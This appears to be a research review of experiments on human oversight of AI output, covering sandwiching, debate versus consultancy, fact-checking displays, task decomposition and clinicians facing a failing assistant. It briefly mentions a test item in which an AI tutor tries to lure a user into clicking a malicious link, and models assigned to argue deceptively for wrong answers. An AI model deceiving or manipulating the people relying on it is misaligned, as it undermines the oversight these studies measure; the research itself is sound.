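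The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than those *p*-values suggest. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a useful improvement is possible. The two gains differ by 12 points, about 1.7 standard errors. Unlike the later experiment, this one shows no sign that help reduced the correction rate. That may be because the correct answer was sometimes the model's second choice, or because people working alone corrected so few of the model's errors on these items that the rate had little room to fall.

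Splitting the question into subtasks produced no correct final answers on the low-confidence items about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini broke the question into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Because GPT-5-mini also wrote the final answer, this is a failure of the whole procedure rather than of the people in it.

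Routing added little here as well. On the full test set of 952 items, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination of human and model answers was right 69.3% of the time. The researchers estimate that their experiment had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and on the deception tasks the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

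### When good advice outweighs bad

AI help doesn't always lead people to miss so many corrections. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests to rule against a defendant who has not responded to a lawsuit. People alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice.

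In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice led teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. The figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that a second assistant can make teams more likely to give up correct answers if it shares the first one's errors.

People can also be too reluctant to take advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on which the AI was right 77% of the time. Their figures imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong, for an average gain of roughly three points. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people kept a correct answer 80% of the time but gave up an incorrect one only 34% of the time.

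The researchers propose collecting the first person's verdict and the AI's separately, and asking a second person to decide when the two disagree. This method beat advice by 4.45 points on average. But when the AI was wrong, the method did 11.9 points worse than advice and 17.2 points worse than a person alone.

If the AI is right, the final answer is right as long as at least one of the two people agrees with it, but if the AI is wrong, both people have to be right. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the other and of the AI. Then *q*₁ is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and *q*₀ is 0.7², or 49%. A single unaided person would score 70% on both. The way the procedure combines the verdicts can therefore lower the correction rate even when nobody sees the AI's answer.

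### Noticing a bad suggestion and changing a verdict

A person's final verdict doesn't show whether they noticed that the model was wrong. They may doubt its suggestion but follow it anyway, or miss the error and keep a correct answer they already had. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both noticing and the final verdict, using an AI system that scores teaching videos.

Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and reasons for each aspect, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the system's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable. They warned the raters that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

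Raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the system's correct scores. They detected 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they changed their own rating in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% of cases with a correct score. Of the ratings they changed after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score. That is about 11 of 312 judgements, so raters seldom adopted the planted errors even though they missed most of them.

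Committing to a rating first probably protected the raters, but it may also have limited how much they gained from good suggestions. On scores the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the system's output. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen that output. When Dong and colleagues used only the raters' first scores as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so even some of that smaller gain may come from rating them a second time.

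## Vary the difficulty of the task and the expertise of the evaluator

How much an assistant helps depends on how hard the work is to check and how much the person checking it already knows. Difficulty can vary a lot within a single task. In Dong and colleagues' experiment on teaching videos, raters caught the largest planted errors almost twice as often as the smallest, so planting only large errors would have made the same raters look much better at finding errors.

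### Floor and ceiling effects

AI assistance makes little difference on items that people already judge correctly without it (a ceiling effect) or can't judge even with it (a floor effect). In the invented example below, novices and experts choose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Items | Novices: alone → with help | Experts: alone → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% → 97% | 99% → 99% |
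| Medium | 60% → 80% | 92% → 95% |
| Hard | 50% → 52% | 60% → 80% |

On the medium items, the assistant seems mainly useful to novices, who gain 20 points while experts gain 3. On the hard items, experts gain 20 points, but novices gain only 2 because they can't tell when the assistant is right. In a test with equal numbers of items at all three difficulty levels, both groups would gain about 8 points on average, which wouldn't show that novices gain most on medium items and experts on hard ones. Effects like these may explain some of the differences between datasets in the study by Shi and colleagues.

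### Sandwiching

Some researchers want to know whether people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. This is hard to test because somebody has to know the right answers to score the result. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design known as *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and clinicians then assess the advice.

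One way to score the result is to calculate how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the help closes:

share of gap closed = (non-experts with help − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "performance gap recovered". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the basic design to software planning, where the non-expert is a user who can't fully specify the software they want.

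Finding a task with the right gap is difficult, so many experiments create the gap artificially. They often use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Almost any fluent reader can answer these questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The experimenter can make such a reader a "non-expert" by allowing only a few minutes with the text or by hiding it.

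This makes it easy to find both groups and to score the answers, but the non-expert lacks only information. A real novice may have all the relevant information and still not understand it, so these results may not apply to, say, a beginner checking a mathematical proof.

### People chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version of sandwiching that used existing answer keys in place of live experts. Participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, or from QuALITY, where they had five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions while able to chat with a language model, and then a different 100 without it.

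| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best of the methods tried) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Both results show complementarity. The help closed about 55% of the gap to experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading questions.

The participants' notes suggest how they did it. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading questions, they asked the model for quotations or distinctive words and searched the story for them, so they could find the evidence and check it themselves.

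The experiment was very small, with only five people starting each task. The researchers excluded one person from each task who did far better alone than the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading questions) and also beat the model. These exclusions kept the model more capable than the non-experts, as the design requires, but they also removed the people with the least to gain. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the model would help someone who already outperformed it.

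The software also showed participants the right answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the model. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback. Even with the feedback, the participants were sometimes badly overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

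*Confirmation bias* describes two later studies that tried to improve on this kind of open conversation, but neither found an overall advantage for people who received the extra help. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, and in the second study experts judged many of the AI-written research guidelines unhelpful.

### Arguments for both answers

Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is another way to help a non-expert. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which would give an advantage to the debater arguing for the true answer.

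In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a minimal version of debate with human writers in place of AI. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each using up to 500 characters and three quotations from the story. The researchers gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All the workers could see the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

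Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable, since half the arguments supported wrong answers.

The writers in the earlier experiment worked independently, so their arguments didn't expose the flaws in each other's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and the researchers later changed the scoring to encourage abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

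| After both rounds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations, more reason to abstain | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments, more reason to abstain | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either scoring system.

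### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and the quotations the debaters chose, which the software verified as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate, with a small penalty for each extra round.

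One study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one advocate who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

The difference in accuracy only just meets the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.04). The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, but the same judges and stories appeared repeatedly. In addition, the researchers added the consultancies several months after the debates had begun.

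With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy, judges were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 40% when human consultants did so.

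Khan and colleagues later found a gain with stronger AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and software again marked which quotations were genuine. In the main test, 21 trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judgements made with only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Those came from a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is less certain than its 10-point gain over consultancy.

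Judges got 12% of debates wrong. In two-thirds of these cases, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In consultancies, judges usually erred because they couldn't get the crucial evidence out of an advocate who was hiding it.

### Why some experiments found a gain and others didn't

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

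| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Help | Comparison | Accuracy: comparison → help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | Chat with a model | Story alone | 48.6% → 76.8% |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Arguments and quotations | Quotations | No clear gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Arguments and quotations | Quotations | 74.8% → 72.2% |
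| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | Debate | One advocate | 74% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | None | Debate | One advocate | 80% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Debate | One advocate | 78% → 88% |

Michael and colleagues suggest that access to the text made debate less useful in the earlier experiments. A judge who can skim the story may pay little attention to arguments they would otherwise have to rely on. But Bowman and colleagues found a large gain even though their participants had the story for five minutes, so access alone can't explain the null results.

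Access may still have left less room for improvement. In the two-turn experiment, judges without arguments were right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer. People who read such stories without a time limit score around 90%, so the arguments could have added only about 10 points, compared with nearly 30 when judges start from 60%.

The *length of the interaction* seems to matter less. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, but its judges were AI models, which may not respond to debate as people do. A later paper states its main result in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*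 (2026).

The quality of the debaters appears to matter. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, human judges became less accurate. Debater quality may also explain why GPT-4 debates had no advantage in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. It explains the two null results less convincingly, since the sample of arguments that Parrish and colleagues graded in the two-turn experiment averaged more than 7 out of 10.

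The choice of baseline probably matters most. In both studies with null results, the comparison group already had the quotations, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with quotations alone. Their AI judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations. Much of the gain from debate may therefore come from having two opponents search the text for evidence, and their arguments may add little.

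Consultancy is a weak baseline in another way, because the advocate is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it as a worst case, and ordinary assistants are usually right more often. Their judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, if the two cases were equally common. With a consultant who was right nine times in ten, the same rates would give

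0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%,

which is about the same as debate. Judges would probably trust such a consultant more, so the two rates would change, but the example shows that debate's advantage may depend on how often the alternative assistant is wrong.

Debate has also done better than a single advocate on questions that involved no hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after receiving help. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single advocate. This comparison starts from what people already believed, so it is closer to ordinary fact-checking. The gain of about 7 points is much smaller than the 28-point gap between debate and no help in the hidden-text experiment.

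### Breaking up programs for less skilled programmers

The hidden-text experiments gave people information they lacked. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make complicated work easier to understand.

GPT-4 wrote programs for 30 difficult competition problems, and each program failed at least one test. An AI system then split each program into smaller functions and described what each function was meant to do, without fixing the errors. The programmers had to find and repair the errors. Splitting up a program can expose an error. In one case, the system put two special conditions in separate functions, and people quickly realised that a third was missing.

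The researchers measured how useful a version of a program was by its *assistive value*,

η = ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) d*t*,

where *s*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the time limit. A version scores highly if people can repair it quickly and thoroughly. The researchers collected these scores and people's comments for different versions, and used five pairs as examples to teach the AI system what a helpful version looks like.

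The 11 experts could solve problems in the hardest category on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and six of them had won medals in national or international competitions. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

| Programs fully repaired (of 30) | Original program | Program in smaller parts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 (30.0%) | 19 (63.3%) |
| Experts | 17 (56.7%) | 27 (90.0%) |

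Non-experts with help did slightly better than experts without it. They also needed 12 minutes, down from 40, to produce programs that passed an average of 68% of the tests.

But each group repaired 10 more programs with help, so the experts stayed eight ahead of the non-experts. The experts' gain might have been larger on harder problems, since with help they had only three programs left to repair. The claim that assisted non-experts match unaided experts is also based on a difference of two programs.

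Wen and colleagues report that the help made a large difference on hard problems but little on easy ones. They classed problems as easy or hard by how long non-experts took to repair them. If they used the same times to measure the gain, the contrast may be partly due to chance. A problem can end up in the hard group because one person was unusually slow on it, and another attempt would probably be faster even without help.

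All the programs were faulty, so the experiment measured how well people repaired errors they had reason to expect. It can't show whether they would have noticed an error in a program that looked correct, or reported errors in a correct one. The researchers note that they didn't test the subtle errors people tend to overlook, and that their non-experts were far more skilled than beginners.

When people compared two versions without repairing either, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. An experimenter therefore can't find out which kind of help works best for non-experts by asking them.

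### Physicians with a failing assistant

People who know a subject may still not notice when an assistant stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people with medical training to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced physicians.

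The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had actually set its recommendations by hand, making it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the later blocks. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before judging each recording. The other half judged it first and could then change their answer, which gave the researchers an unaided baseline.

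Participants were right 81.5% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI, and 58.3% of the time in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so 58.3% is also the rate at which participants corrected it. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had probably not become much harder. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the AI than without it.

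Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation did not protect participants. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. The judge-first group's confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI got worse, even though those answers remained about as accurate. The researchers suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI because they had heard it was very accurate.

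Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether anything had changed, 18 said it had.

Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but they had only 11 experienced physicians, split between two groups, so they could easily have missed one. They chose the sample size to test whether the timing of the recommendation mattered. Few participants specialised in cardiology, and on average they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5, so the study didn't really test leading experts. The malfunction was also unusually fast and severe, and the only other information participants had about the patient was a short description.

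### Novices and experts on the same items

Direct comparisons suggest that experts resist bad advice better than novices but are still vulnerable to it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

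These figures don't include unaided readings, so they can't show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In 93 assisted diagnoses, the pathologist repeated the AI's mistake. But in 81 of those, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 12.

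AI advice can do more harm than good, even among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assisted judgements, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did.

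Novices can also benefit from being less sceptical. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online workers with no tutoring experience made the same kinds of teaching decisions with AI help. The novices followed the AI more often and were more accurate overall because it was usually right, but they followed it too often when it was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected good advice, and with AI help they did not outperform whichever did better alone, the tutors or the AI.

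Experts may resist bad advice because they already know the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view. Arguments for a false claim were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor proxy for knowledge, since 45% of the first answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

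Experts may also use AI differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while analysing data with an AI agent. Experts broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's output, while novices tended to paste in requests and accept the results. Expertise affected whether the finished work was valid more than whether it looked complete. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) similarly found that experts mostly used an assistant to check answers during a test, and were more likely than novices to notice when it made something up.

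The evidence on expertise is limited. Several of these studies included only a handful of experts, and "novice" can mean anyone from a capable programmer to an online worker with no training. Tutors and online workers may differ in motivation as well as knowledge. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT typically had years of Python experience, but that study included no beginners for comparison.

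Showing that one group gains more than another takes a much larger experiment than showing that either gains at all. Suppose AI assistance raises novices' flaw-finding rate from 40% to 60% and experts' from 60% to 70%. By the earlier formula, detecting the novices' gain takes about 95 independent judgements per condition. Detecting the 10-point difference between the two gains takes about 730 in each of the four conditions, or more than 2,900 in total.

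## Vary what the assistant shows and how long people use it

How much a fact-checking assistant helps people depends on which parts of its output they see and how experienced they are with the task. Jain and colleagues varied both. In an early round, search results and quotations made people more accurate, but adding the assistant's conclusions had no clear benefit. After people had practised, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest display made them less accurate.

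### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

The test set was 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. The participants were online workers with no special skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and the researchers marked them wrong on any sentence they said they couldn't assess.

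In the first round, 475 people rated sentences without help, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The assistant, built on the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, also rated every sentence on its own.

| Who judged the sentences | Right (of 1,918) |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| Majority of people without help | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with unassisted people judging 280 sentences | 89.3% |
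| Model, with people who saw evidence judging the same 280 | 91.3% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the model.)

### Routing by confidence

The last two rows of the table depend on routing, which uses the model's confidence to choose between its verdict and people's. The model rated each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate" 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the more common answer, so it could not fall below 0.5. For 280 sentences, confidence was 0.62 or less, meaning that the runs were not far from evenly split. The system used people's majority verdict on those sentences and the model's verdict on the rest.

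On the 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The published totals imply that on the other 1,638, the model was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Low confidence therefore picked out sentences that were much harder for the model but only somewhat harder for people. The accuracy of the combined system is

(1,638 / 1,918) × 92.4% + (280 / 1,918) × 71.3% = 89.3%.

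This improvement on the model alone is statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), but the estimate may be slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. A range of other thresholds also beat the model, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact number. Routing does require a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it gained almost nothing on the more varied tasks that Xu and colleagues tried.

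### How much of the gain came from the evidence

Showing people evidence appears to add another two percentage points, from 89.3% to 91.3%. That is about 38 of the 1,918 sentences. People judged only 280 of the sentences, and all of the improvement has to come from those, so their accuracy on them must have risen by about 14 points.

The paper's own figures for the 280 sentences nearly match this. The majority verdict was right on 71.3% of them without help and 84.5% with evidence, a rise of 13.2 points, or 37 sentences. A rise of 1.9 points in the total equals 13.0 points on the 280, and rounding explains the difference.

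The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the evidence, because the unassisted verdicts came from the first round and the assisted ones from a later round open to people who had already taken part. Some of the 13 points may therefore be due to practice.

A better estimate comes from a round in between, in which separate groups worked with and without evidence at the same time. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% without help and 73.3% with evidence, a gain of 6 points. If the majority verdict had also gained 6 points, the total would have risen by 0.9 points instead of 2. This estimate is rough because voting can enlarge or shrink a gain.

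### Nine forms of help

The round in between had ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output. Each condition had about 72 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. "Evidence" means quotations the assistant selected from its search results. The percentages refer to the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
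|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
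| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two full outputs, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Evidence was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when the model was wrong. In the 2023 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages had the same advantage over ChatGPT's explanations.

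The full output had the largest effects in both directions, raising accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowering it by about 16 when the model was wrong. On-screen warnings that the assistant could be misleading evidently weren't enough to prevent that drop.

The case for showing evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Its overall gain has a *p*-value of 0.023, which would be fairly convincing in an experiment that tested only one form of help. But if none of the nine forms worked, nine independent comparisons would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one *p*-value that low. Showing evidence also significantly outperformed only two of the other eight forms, the verdict with confidence and the pair of opposing outputs.

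The split depends on whether the model's final verdict was right, but the model could find a good quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence.

Extra time is unlikely to explain the benefit of evidence. Every form of help made people slower, but people given only search results took the longest and showed no clear gain.

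The best display also depends on how often the model is right. If *P* is the share of sentences the model gets right, and the rates in the table stay the same, the full output does better than evidence when

86*P* + 45(1 − *P*) > 79.3*P* + 64(1 − *P*),

which is true when *P* is above about 74%. The model was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that went to people, so evidence did better there. The rates would not stay exactly the same on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays overtook evidence when the model was more confident. An experimenter who compares displays on a full dataset could therefore choose the wrong one for the difficult items that people will actually receive.

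### Arguments for and against each option

European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network to test how AI could help with these reports. Their 450 participants, all in Germany, each saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For an illegal post, they had to pick the provision of German criminal law it broke.

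A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw a recommended provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against the possible provisions, with none recommended. The AI's help was right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other. When it was wrong, one version recommended an incorrect provision and the other gave that same provision the strongest arguments.

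| | Recommendation and rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to be chance. The difference when it was right may be chance, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 13 points with the arguments to a gain of about 4, so the arguments could do real harm when the AI is right.

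In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw two sides had the lowest overall accuracy. In both experiments, though, they did much better than people who saw one side and a verdict when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the fact-checkers who saw two sides lost nearly all the benefit of good advice, while the people reporting posts seem to have kept most of it. One possible reason is length, because the fact-checkers had to read two full outputs, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored them.

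Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, for example when it cited the law against inciting crime for a post that incited hatred. The arguments' advantage was largest on these near misses and smaller when the AI favoured an irrelevant law, such as the one on forging data. An experimenter who planted only irrelevant suggestions would have found a smaller difference between the two designs.

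The AI was wrong half the time, unlike most real assistants. With the rates in the table, the recommendation would give higher overall accuracy if the AI were right on more than about 86% of posts. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on the small difference in the first row.

The accuracy results compare only the two forms of help, so they don't show whether either was better than no help. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms. With the arguments, people chose the right law more often but did not write better reasons for their reports.

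Each participant saw the AI's help on only two illegal posts, one of them with an error, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the help was or to tire of reading arguments. Someone who reviews posts every day might start to skim the arguments, and the advantage could shrink, which wouldn't show up in a single short session.

### When practice replaces the assistant

Jain and colleagues ran a final round with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. The round had four conditions, with an average of 471 people in each. The table compares individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

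| | No help | Search results and evidence | Full output with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round | 67.3% | 73.3% | No clear change |
| Final round | 74.1% | No clear change | 70.0% |

In the final round, people without help were about as accurate as people with evidence had been in the earlier round. The quotations may have given beginners what experienced checkers find for themselves. The full output, which had made no clear difference overall, lowered accuracy by 4 points in the final round (*p* = 0.004).

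Routing still improved on the model alone, which was right on 87.7% of all sentences. The combined system was right on 90.3% with unassisted people, 90.5% with people who saw evidence, and 88.9% with people who saw the full output and its confidence. Evidence now added only 0.2 percentage points. Practice alone had raised the unassisted system from 89.3% to 90.3%, halfway to the 91.3% that the researchers had earlier reached with evidence.

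The researchers compared averages for each round and did not track individual improvement, so some of the rise could have occurred because people who were good at the task were more willing to do it again.

Motivation may have a similar effect to practice. In a side experiment, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With this bonus, showing people evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, a smaller gain than before and no longer statistically significant. Even with the bonus, the full output misled people when the model was wrong.

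A one-session experiment would have found a useful gain from evidence in the earlier round and none in the final one. Each result would be correct, but only for people with that much experience. An experimenter who retests an assistant later therefore needs a new unassisted group each time, with as much practice as the assisted group. The assistants also change. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers to continue this work, plans to start by building better combinations of human and AI judges.

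### When the help goes away

Using an assistant can also change how people work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants practised on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others practised alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so users could ask for the answer. The software then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

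| Trial | People recruited | Solved alone: after AI help / after no help | Skipped: after AI help / after no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three trials. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second trial could be due to chance.

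The 17-point difference in the first trial is probably too large an estimate of the assistant's effect. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the assistant could solve them without knowing any arithmetic. This rule excluded 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with AI. In the second trial, the researchers instead screened people with a short test before anyone received help. The exclusion rates were then similar, and the difference fell to 6 points.

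How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without help, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had help. People chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference. But the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation.

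These trials did not involve finding errors, and they tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with regular use.

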